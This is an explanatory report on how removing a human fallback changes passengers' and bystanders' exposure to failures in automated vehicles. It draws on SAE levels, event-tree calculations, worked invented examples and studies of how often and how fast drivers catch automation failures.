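# How losing a human fallback changes users' exposure to failure in automated systems

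## What a human fallback does and which systems have none

A human fallback is a person whose job is to notice a machine's failure and act before it causes harm, such as a pilot watching an autopilot or a driver whose car steers itself along a motorway. Partially automated systems need this person to supervise the machine or take over on request. Fully automated systems, of which robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are the best known, operate within set limits and must handle their own failures within those limits. Removing the person changes how often a failure reaches the end user, meaning the passenger, patient or account owner. Because it also removes the person's own mistakes, it is not obvious in advance whether failures will reach users more or less often.

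A human fallback provides an additional safeguard when an automated system fails. Suppose a car's forward radar no longer detects objects reliably, and motorway traffic has stopped beyond a bend. If a driver is supervising the automation, she can see the brake lights, realise that the car is not slowing, and press the pedal. If the driver's seat is empty and a passenger is reading in the back, the car will hit the queue unless its other sensors detect the stationary traffic, its software detects the radar fault in time to stop the car, or a separate emergency brake activates.

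SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering association's reference document on driving automation, describes a similar pair of cases in which a faulty brake caliper makes a car pull to the left in stop-and-go traffic. If a driver is supervising, they see the car leaving its lane and correct the steering or switch off the automation. If the automation has to cope alone, it detects the deviation, steers back and keeps driving in a limited way until it can stop safely. Both cases end well because they were written to illustrate definitions, so they are not evidence of how often a driver or a computer would succeed.

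### The chain from fault to harm

Safety engineers break an accident into steps. A fault is a defect in a part, such as a cracked wire, a dirty lens or a software bug. It becomes a failure when it stops the system from doing its job. The joint ISO edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the automation from reliably performing its share of the driving. A hazard is a dangerous state of the whole vehicle. An SAE International presentation on automated driving listed four hazards: the vehicle leaves the roadway, loses traction or stability, comes too close to threatening objects, or breaks traffic rules and norms. A hazard leads to harm if outside conditions are bad enough.

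In the car with the bad radar, a damaged connector (the fault) causes missing detections (the failure), so the car closes on a stationary queue (the hazard) and collides with it. SAE treats the hazards as identical at every level of automation, which makes sense because a car drifting off the road is equally dangerous whether a person or a computer is driving. Removing the driver does change how many failures turn into hazards and how many hazards end in a collision.

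A person can break the chain at either point, but has to notice the problem, decide what to do and act within the time available. Noticing can be difficult because it depends on what the driver can see, hear or feel of the failure. SAE distinguishes monitoring, which means actively checking, from receptivity, which means being able to respond to a signal, as people can to a fire alarm they weren't monitoring. A receptive driver will feel a burst tyre dragging the car sideways, but will feel nothing when a radar drops objects from its output. If the software does not detect the loss either, there is no alarm. Only somebody already watching the road has much chance of catching such a silent failure, which the machine neither detects nor announces.

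Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, cite four requirements for effective oversight of AI: the overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and intend to fulfil the purpose of the oversight. They classify fatigue and excessive trust in the machine as failures of the human component, and late notification and too little reaction time as failures of the process. The distinction matters when reading an accident report, because a driver who had one second to respond may look inattentive when the design didn't allow enough time.

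SAE's definition of a system failure excludes momentary lapses in driver-support features caused by design limits rather than a malfunction. SAE states that these features cannot recognise or respond to some events, which is why a driver must supervise them. The driver therefore covers for both broken parts and situations the system was not designed to handle. A passenger whose car hits a stationary lorry is hurt in either case, so an account of what reaches the end user has to count both as failures.

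### Who must respond

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. For this report, it is enough to distinguish them by who must respond when the system fails. SAE explicitly rejects reading the levels as a scale of sophistication, though people often do.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who must respond when it fails | Role of the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
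| 0 | At most, warnings and momentary emergency interventions | The driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who supervises throughout | Driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving, within its operating limits | The user, on request or when a vehicle fault is evident | Fallback-ready user |
| 4 | Does all the driving, within its operating limits | The system | Passenger |
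| 5 | Does all the driving, wherever a typical driver could | The system | Passenger |

Operating limits are the roads, speeds, weather or tasks for which a system is approved. In driving, they are formally called the operational design domain. SAE points out that driverless airport shuttles have operated at level 4 for decades within narrow limits, on fixed courses behind physical barriers.

At level 2 the driver cannot wait for an alert, because the automation may fail without producing one. At level 3 the user may stop supervising but must stay ready to take over. In an example from iTeh Standards, when a radar sensor fails, the system alerts the user to take over and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds in the meantime. This works only if the system detects its own fault. A level 4 system must operate safely even if nobody takes over. It may still prompt the person in the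 driver's seat to resume driving when the motorway ends, but if that person is asleep, it must stop the car by itself.

The human fallback disappears between SAE levels 3 and 4. SAE uses "partial driving automation" only for level 2 and "full driving automation" only for level 5. This report uses the terms more broadly, so partial automation also includes level 3, and full automation begins at level 4.

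A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, this may mean parking on the hard shoulder, returning to a depot, or stopping in the current lane. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. Drafters of the UN's new rules used "mitigated risk condition" instead, but the problem remained. In *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a comment on reporting duties, SAE International observed that the draft required no report when a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe stopping place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. A car stopped in a live lane may therefore meet the definition even though other traffic could still hit it and injure its passenger.

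Those UN rules, which a vehicle standards forum adopted in June 2026, are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They replace the six levels with a simpler division. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a company's summary of the rules, describes one class of feature that needs a fallback user and another that does not. Even when there is a fallback user, the vehicle must bring itself to a controlled state if that user does not respond, so the user is still a safeguard but no longer the last one. SAE's level 3 does not require a system to stop itself in all circumstances, though it may be able to in some.

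A vehicle's SAE level does not reliably show whether it has a human fallback, because SAE assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intention, regardless of what people actually do. A level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user, but provides no safeguard. A prototype designed for level 4 remains level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to brake, so it has a human fallback that its level does not show. An empty driver's seat does not prove that a vehicle lacks a human fallback either, because the 2021 edition allows for a level 3 vehicle whose fallback user sits elsewhere and drives it by wireless link.

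### In, on and out of the loop

Outside driving, people more often describe the human's role in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information and acts on it. In Chiodo and colleagues' definitions, a human in the loop is an active part of the process, a human on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary, and a system with the human out of the loop runs without direct human intervention. Suppose a software agent pays a company's invoices. If a clerk must approve each payment, the clerk is in the loop. If payments go out while the clerk watches a list and can halt them, the clerk is on the loop. If nobody is watching, the human is out of the loop.

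If a clerk has to approve payments before they go out, users face delays when the clerk is away. If the clerk only supervises the system, it keeps sending payments during that time, including incorrect ones.

Chiodo and colleagues consider the usual terms too loose and propose a stricter test borrowed from computability theory. They model the machine as a program that can pause to ask a human a question. A question counts as real only if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. If the program asks no real questions and the human can only halt it, they call the arrangement trivial monitoring. If it asks exactly one and then outputs the answer, the human performs an "endpoint action". If it can ask more than one, with no limit fixed beforehand, they call this "involved interaction". In their example, a route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject,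 offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start.

"Trivial" refers to the human's effect on the computation. The paper treats the power to stop a machine as a crucial safety role. Stopping a machine is easier than correcting it, because a person only has to recognise an error, not be able to do the task. But stopping protects people only when the stopped state is safe, as it is when someone rejects a bad route. Stopping a car in the fast lane might hurt someone.

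These terms fit driving only roughly. A level 2 driver is on the loop but has a steering wheel, so they can correct the system as well as stop it. A level 3 user is more like a doctor on call. A level 4 passenger is out of the loop, though remote staff may still assist by responding to the vehicle's requests.

### Whom a failure can reach

The meaning of "user" varies in this field. SAE applies it to drivers, passengers, and the staff who dispatch vehicles or assist them remotely. Comparing the two terms, Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* notes that the UN's "ADS user" covers occupants, drivers, fallback users and passengers. "End user" is narrower than SAE's term and means the person whom the system serves and who is directly affected by its failures.

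In a robotaxi, the user is the passenger, and the operator is the company that puts the vehicle into service. In *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022) modelled a level 4 ride-hailing fleet with no safety drivers and divided the operator's work between two centres. Staff at one monitor the vehicles, talk to passengers and can send a vehicle new waypoints, but cannot drive it. Staff at the other inspect and maintain the fleet. Both groups can prevent harm to the passenger, or contribute to it, without being in the car. Bystanders such as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars can be hurt without having chosen the system. The UN drafts have a separate term for them, "Other Road User", which appears in the meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. A full account of risk has to include bystanders, but their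 exposure is separate from the passenger's and may change differently.

At levels 2 and 3, the person in the driver's seat is both end user and fallback. Drivers have a strong reason to catch the system's failures, since missing one may put them in a crash, and they may also take the blame. Chiodo and colleagues call a human who absorbs accountability while a faulty system carries on a "moral crumple zone". The FIA, the international motoring federation, argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. A child in the back seat of a level 2 car is an end user but not a fallback. If software replaces the driver, the child depends on the software for protection instead of the driver, while the driver loses a means of self-protection as well as a job.

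### The checks that remain

In this report, exposure analysis means listing the failures, the checks on each and the people they can reach, then calculating how much harm gets past the checks and which contributor it comes from. It combines established risk methods, several of which Correa-Jullian and colleagues review. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree traces an initial failure forward, branching at each check according to whether the check works. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. System-theoretic process analysis examines how interactions between parts could cause problems, including when no part has broken.

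In an event tree of the radar fault, full automation removes one branch point, the driver, but others can remain. SAE International describes a level 4 system that switches to a redundant computing module when one module fails, and the ISO edition describes a car that uses backup power to reach its stop. Some vehicles have a separate function that brings them to a controlled halt in their path even after the automated driver has failed completely. In the fleet that Correa-Jullian and colleagues modelled, maintenance staff inspect each vehicle before its shift, monitoring staff can order a stop, and the passenger can request an emergency stop. The passenger's request preserves a small part of the human fallback, although nobody relies on the passenger to notice anything.

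How much protection the remaining checks give depends on whether they can fail together, as well as on how many there are. A driver's eyes share no wiring with the radar, but automatic emergency braking might. From level 3 upwards, SAE treats crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system, and the different systems in a vehicle can share processors and code, so a single fault could disable both the automation and its backup. Keeping the driver as a fallback is not always worthwhile either. The ISO edition allows the designers of a level 4 system to prevent people from taking over in order to reduce the risk of a crash.

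## How to calculate exposure with and without a person

An event tree gives a figure for exposure once every branch has a number. As Correa-Jullian and colleagues explain, the frequency of each outcome follows from how often the initial failure occurs and how likely each later event is. With one branch for the human fallback, the calculation for a car fits on a line:

injuries per million miles = sum over all kinds of failure of [ r × (1 − c) × h ] + e

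Here r is the number of failures of one kind per million miles, and c is the catch rate, the share of those failures that the person stops in time, so r × (1 − c) is the number that the person doesn't stop. The chance that one of these injures somebody is h, which accounts for anything that can still prevent an injury, such as automatic emergency braking, another driver swerving, or luck. The last term, e, is the number of injuries that the person causes by mistake, for example by grabbing the wheel when the car was driving safely and steering it into the next lane. A passenger's exposure includes only injuries to passengers.

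Removing the person sets c and e to zero, so exposure is the sum of r × h. If nothing else changes, a fallback is worth having as long as it prevents more injuries (r × c × h, summed over the kinds of failure) than it causes (e). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise requires effective oversight to reduce both the AI's risks and those that human intervention introduces.

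### Filling in the terms

The first step is to list the kinds of failure. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest drawing the steps that the human and the machine each take, marking every point where one passes information to the other, and asking what could go wrong there. This can identify problems that a list of broken parts would miss. In their example, a fictional system recommends a landing sequence to an air traffic controller, and the recommendation might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. After a few of these problems, the controller may start ignoring the system, or may follow it without understanding it and so stop being a check on it.

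The catch rate, c, is the chance that the person notices the failure multiplied by the chance that they then respond correctly in time. If drivers notice 99.5% of failures and respond correctly in time to 99.5% of those, c is about 99%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar split for reactor operators in its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022). It calculates the probability of human error as 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). Pc is the chance that the operator misses a cue, misunderstands the situation, decides wrongly or carries out the action incorrectly. Pt is the chance that the action takes longer than the time available. The catch rate is therefore (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

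Time needs its own factor because even an attentive person may not have enough of it. If a failure leaves two seconds to respond and half of all drivers need longer, c cannot exceed 50% even if every driver is watching the road. Estimating Pt means comparing the distribution of times people need with the distribution of times the situation allows. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory evaluated this part of the method for the NRC, it asked experts for good practices and cautions on estimating both.

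For some failures, c is zero however alert the person is. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes how Britain's safety regulator treats operators at fuel depots and chemical plants. The regulator credits operators as a layer of protection only if they can "detect – think – do" and are independent of the control system. Operators who rely on the control system's own sensor get no credit. Likewise, in the car with the failing radar, a driver who relies on a dashboard picture drawn from radar data cannot see the stationary queue that they could see through the windscreen.

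### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a car's automation fails 100 times per million miles, its driver catches 99% of the failures, and 10% of the uncaught failures injure someone. That gives 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 injuries per million miles. Without the driver, and with nothing else changed, the rate is 100 × 0.1 = 10, a hundredfold rise.

Removing the person multiplies exposure by 1 ÷ (1 − c), which depends only on the catch rate, c. Exposure would rise tenfold at a catch rate of 90% and a thousandfold at 99.9%. Removing a good fallback therefore raises exposure by a much larger factor than removing a mediocre one, and a small error in estimating a high catch rate can change the result a lot.

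The driver's own mistakes can also cause injuries. If they add e = 0.05 injuries per million miles, the supervised total is 0.15. A driverless car with the same h has the same injury rate when r × 0.1 = 0.15, which is 1.5 failures per million miles, or about 1/67 of the supervised car's failure rate. If the driver's mistakes caused no injuries, the driverless car's failure rate would have to be 1/100 of the supervised car's.

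Gaps this large, and larger, do occur. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver, and showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. The result shows that a system can be labeled level 4 and still crash far more often than an ordinary driver, but it is weak evidence about the companies that already carry passengers, because Autoware.Universe isn't a commercial robotaxi.

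### What the average catch rate hides

A catch rate of 99% can be an average of very different rates. Suppose 80 of the 100 failures are slow and visible, such as a gradual drift towards the kerb, and the driver catches 99.9% of them. The other 20 are silent, and the driver catches 95.4% of them. An uncaught failure of either kind still has a 10% chance of causing injury.

| Kind of failure | Failures per million miles | Catch rate | Injuries with the driver | Injuries without the driver |
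|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and visible | 80 | 99.9% | 0.008 | 8 |
| Silent | 20 | 95.4% | 0.092 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 99% | 0.1 | 10 |

Silent failures are a fifth of all failures, but they cause 92% of the injuries when the driver is in place. Removing the driver increases injuries from visible failures a thousandfold and injuries from silent failures about 22-fold, so visible failures then cause 80% of the injuries.

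An engineer who worked only from accidents in supervised cars would therefore concentrate on silent failures. But most injuries in the driverless version would come from visible failures, which hardly appeared in the accident data because drivers spotted them so easily. Even if the engineer eliminated every visible failure, the silent ones would still cause 2 injuries per million miles, about 13 times the supervised total of 0.15.

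### When the person and the machine fail on the same scenes

The value of c has to be estimated from cases where the machine has failed, because the person's general performance may be a poor guide to it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the hazards. Without that assumption, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It is 20% if the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, in which case the assistant adds no protection.

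Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, write the dependence as an extra term:

chance that both miss = (machine's average miss rate × person's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the person, and negative when each tends to do well where the other does badly. The paper's example is a computer tool that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. The example's numbers are realistic in size but don't describe a real product. The tool misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. When it misses a cancer, the reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones.

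Suppose 20% of the cancers in a trial are difficult. The tool then misses 13.8% overall and the reader 23.5%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss about 3.2% of cancers. Calculating the rate separately for easy and difficult cancers, then combining the results in proportion, gives 8.4%, more than two and a half times as many, because most of the tool's misses are difficult cancers, which the reader often misses too.

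The example also implies that a person's catch rate depends on how many of the cases are difficult. With the same tool, the same reader catches 39% of the tool's misses in the trial and 54% in everyday screening, where only 10% of the cancers in this example are difficult. A catch rate measured on a test track full of difficult scenes may likewise be wrong for ordinary roads.

Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that, in general, a redundant system should be less reliable than an assumption of independence predicts whenever the chance of failure varies with operating conditions. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), which models people working with AI advice, defends assuming independence for easy cases, where human mistakes are sparse and close to random, but hard cases matter most for a fallback. The same paper warns that the figures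 can differ substantially from those calculated under independence when human and model share systematic weaknesses, such as particular visual artefacts.

In driving, low sun can dazzle both a camera and a driver. Suppose the driver in the invented example misses 1% of hazards on an ordinary day but 10% in low sun, and the automation fails only in low sun. The right value of c is then 90%, not 99%, so the supervised car causes 1 injury per million miles from uncaught failures instead of 0.1. Removing the driver would raise that rate tenfold rather than a hundredfold. When the driver and the automation share a weakness, supervision prevents fewer injuries than the driver's ordinary performance suggests, so removing the driver adds less risk.

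The machine can also lead a person to repeat its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI model's two candidate answers to a question adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The model had low confidence on these questions, which is where independent human judgment would have been most useful. Answering questions is very different from driving, but a driver who sees the car continue without braking may also conclude that the road is clear.

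c and r are also linked, because a driver has less reason to stay alert if the automation rarely fails. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a safety case for road tests has to consider how well supervisors perform given the failures they can expect. Suppose engineers halve the failures in the invented example from 100 to 50 per million miles, and the catch rate falls from 99% to 98%. One failure per million miles still gets past the driver, the same as before. If the catch rate falls to 97%, the number rises to 1.5.

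### The driverless car is a different car

The hundredfold rise is for a car that loses its driver but is otherwise unchanged. A real driverless design also changes r and h. A level 4 vehicle has to detect its own faults, stay within its operating limits and bring itself to a safe stop. Tighter operating limits reduce r by keeping the car away from scenes it handles badly. Stopping, or slowing down before an impact, reduces h. In the fleet that Correa-Jullian and colleagues modelled, an empty car with a fault that isn't safety-critical can drive itself to the depot at reduced speed.

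The break-even condition therefore applies to the product r × h, which has to fall to 0.15 in the invented example. Either 1.5 failures with a 10% chance of injury or five failures with a 3% chance would meet it. A car that also lowers the chance of injury by stopping itself can therefore break even with less than a 67-fold cut in failures.

A driverless design also adds failures. A false alarm in the self-diagnosis can stop the car in a live lane, where a driver would have ignored the warning and carried on. Nobody is there to smell burning or notice an open door. An analyst who just removes the driver from the supervised car's list of failures will miss these.

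### Whose injuries the average counts

The total injury rate per million miles can fall while some people's exposure rises. Suppose the supervised total of 0.15 injuries is made up of 0.12 to people in the car and 0.03 to pedestrians. If a driverless version causes 0.06 to each group, the total falls by a fifth, to 0.12, but pedestrians' exposure doubles.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department were in the Tenderloin, an economically distressed district, and asks whether the usual definition of risk can account for a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. A citywide average would hide such a shift. The district's 15% share of incidents doesn't show whether its residents were at higher risk, which depends on how many of the city's robotaxi miles were driven there.

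Averages over roads and weather have the same weakness. A passenger who travels only at night needs a figure calculated from night values of r, c and h.

### Reading a record made with a safety driver

Companies usually test automated cars with a trained safety driver at the wheel, so the longest early records come from supervised cars. Such a record isn't enough to predict how the car would do without a driver, because it contains only the end result, r × (1 − c) × h plus e, and very different cars can produce the same result. Leaving e aside, 0.1 injuries per million miles could come from a car that would cause 10 on its own, with a driver who catches 99% of its failures, or from a car that would cause 1 on its own, with a driver who catches 90%.

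Tesla reports more miles between collisions with FSD (Supervised), a system that drives while its owner watches, than in manual driving or for the average US driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that these figures describe the human and the automation together. It adds that factors other than the software may contribute to the difference. Early users may be more attentive than most or choose easier roads and better weather, and the average driver's car is often older and lacks safety technology.

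The robotaxi company Waymo used simulation to estimate what would have happened if its human operators had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, all but 65,000 of them with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 20 actual contacts with other vehicles or people, 19 of them with an operator aboard. Each time an operator took over, Waymo later fed the recorded sensor data back into the software the car had been running and simulated what the car would have done. The simulated car touched something in 27 cases. Without operators, the miles they supervised might therefore have produced about 46 contacts instead of 19. Most of the actual and simulated contacts were minor, but five of the eight most serious, those with an actual or expected airbag deployment, were simulated.

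The simulation's results depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo vehicle's lane at night. The simulated Waymo stopped completely and the other car hit it at 29 mph, but only because the team assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive. They also ran the simulations with the 2019 software, because newer versions had been improved using lessons from the same takeovers and would have made the results look too good.

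Counting takeovers can't replace this work. In Waymo's data, fewer than 0.1% of takeovers would have led to any contact if the driver hadn't taken over. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites earlier Google and Waymo simulations in which about one in five would have ended in a collision. The figures differ so much largely because Waymo's paper counted every time the automation was switched off, for any reason, while the older figure covers only reported takeovers by drivers who believed they had to act immediately to prevent danger. If r counts takeovers, h has to fit the same definition of a takeover.

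*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that even a careful definition leaves errors in both directions. Safety drivers sometimes take over needlessly because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar situations. They also miss dangers that the car has missed too, and if luck prevents a crash, nobody records anything. A falling takeover rate can mean that the car has improved, that the driver has become less watchful, or that the company has found a way to improve its statistics. It also doesn't show that the latest software is safe, since an update may make the car worse, and nobody will know until it fails.

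Zhao and colleagues also calculated how far an assessor can rely on earlier evidence after a change. Their imagined assessor is 90% sure, before any road tests, that a car meets a very strict safety target. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Then the car gets a major update or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the car is no less safe than before, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The calculation covers new software and new places, not the loss of a safety driver. But a company that removes the driver will find it even harder to rely on earlier evidence, because it already has good reason to think that the car has lost one of its safeguards.

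## How often people catch a machine's failure

In two experiments on failures that came without warning, drivers caught at most 72% of the failures in one and about 85% in the other. Both rates are well below the 99% in the invented example. Both experiments took place in artificial settings, so neither rate measures how often drivers catch failures on ordinary roads.

To catch a machine's failure, a person must be watching, notice that something is wrong, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time. A driver who gets each of these five steps right 97% of the time, given success at the earlier steps, catches about 86% of failures (0.97⁵).

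### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people cannot keep watch for unlikely faults. Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

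The half-hour limit comes from vigilance studies, and a driver has more to look at on a road than on a dial. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard during a 40-minute simulated drive. Overall, people supervising Level 2 automation did about as well as people driving by hand. But their performance declined more as the drive went on, and they became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

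Outside the laboratory, drivers also do other things while the automation is on. One car owner quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and the automation switched itself off. Reliable automation encourages this kind of over-reliance. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once the automation had worked acceptably for a long time.

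### Seeing a hazard without acting on it

In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues distinguished noticing a hazard from acting on it. They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town at 30 mph four times, by hand and with hands-off level 2 automation, in daylight and after dark. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car either created a hazard or looked as if it might. The researchers had told all the drivers that the automation could not detect hazards.

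Eye trackers showed that drivers looked at the real hazards about equally early whether they were driving by hand or supervising the automation, but they braked or steered 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later when supervising. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, people driving by hand typically responded 0.6 seconds before the crossing began, and people supervising the automation responded 0.4 seconds after. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres in that extra second.

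Supervising drivers were also less likely to respond to pedestrians who walked up to the road and stopped. Someone driving by hand may slow down a little in case a pedestrian steps out, whereas a supervising driver tends to wait to see what the pedestrian does. Waiting avoids needless interventions, but it leaves less time to react if the pedestrian does step out.

Some drivers never act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had tried explaining the system's limitations and the driver's responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

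Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to mistaken expectations, saying that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. Some drivers may have thought a bag was harmless to hit, and a test track may have felt safer than a road, so the rate in real traffic could be lower than 28%. Still, the result is strong evidence that making people look at the road is not enough to ensure that they act.

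### Hard cases for people out of practice

Bainbridge argues that designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they can. Operators keep the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including many rare and difficult ones, but lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

Her example is an operator who has to move a chemical process to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long time spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner, and may then not know whether an odd reading means that the plant is faulty or that they misjudged their last correction. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after losing some of it through lack of practice.

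People who take over from a machine also lack a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately must decide on very little information. A driver who looks up from a film similarly doesn't know which cars have been overtaking or whether one is in the blind spot.

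Checking the machine's decisions can be even harder. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its reasoning as it works. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge asked whose decision should prevail when the person and the computer disagree, given that the company may have installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

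Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements, and its argument fits some jobs better than others. People who still drive by hand on many trips keep up their basic skills, unlike operators who rarely touch the controls. The risk is greater for people who never learned to do the task by hand. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

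*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of level 3 driving, cites evidence that faster responses can come with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. An experiment that records only when drivers first touch the controls may therefore count a dangerous swerve as a successful takeover.

### When the car requests a takeover

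At level 3, the car issues a takeover request when the driver must take control, so the driver doesn't have to discover the failure unaided. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. They measured the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. This time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

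Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds to drivers' response time. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster when the request to take over used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. They also responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so they may make drivers look quicker than they would be at their first real failure. But drivers took longer when they had more time available, which suggests many of the slower ones could have responded faster.

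An average takeover time doesn't give a catch rate. As Zhang and colleagues point out, collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and the averages exclude anyone who never responded, such as a driver who slept through the request. To estimate the catch rate, a researcher would have to find what share of everyone who received a request took over and avoided harm in the time available.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give drivers to take over. Experiments commonly allow a distracted driver 7 seconds. In one reviewed study, young drivers talking on the phone in moderate traffic took 3.7 seconds on average to make their first deliberate input. A 7-second limit would leave them 3.3 seconds to avoid a collision by steering or braking. Another study found that drivers needed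 at least 4 seconds left after their first input to keep collisions down to a preset rate.

In their review, Liang and colleagues found that the recommended time limits, averaged across several experiments, gave drivers 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 seconds afterwards, or nearly 9 seconds in all. The researchers favour adjusting the limit to the driver and the situation because some people take far longer than average. A longer limit isn't always better, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

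Nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Takeover times in simulators may therefore be a poor guide to those in real cars.

### When nothing announces the failure

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested silent failures in a simulator. Their 48 participants, aged 23 to 42, were all familiar with driver-assistance systems. Each supervised a level 2 car as it drove around a town. The car failed to respond to six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and gave no alarm. Some drivers had a windscreen display that put boxes around detected objects or showed the planned path, so they could spot the mistake from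 a missing box or a path through a pedestrian.

The researchers counted a takeover when a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the results and failed to in 32, a catch rate of about 85%. Removing a driver with that catch rate would let about seven times as many of these failures through.

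Ordinary drivers would probably do worse than those in the experiment, who had all practised on a silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive. They could see each hazard, or a clue to it, for 8 to 15 seconds. The simulator also paused as soon as a driver acted, so even braking late counted as a success. On average, drivers acted with little more than a second to spare. At 30 mph, that leaves about 15 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to brake to a halt on a dry road.

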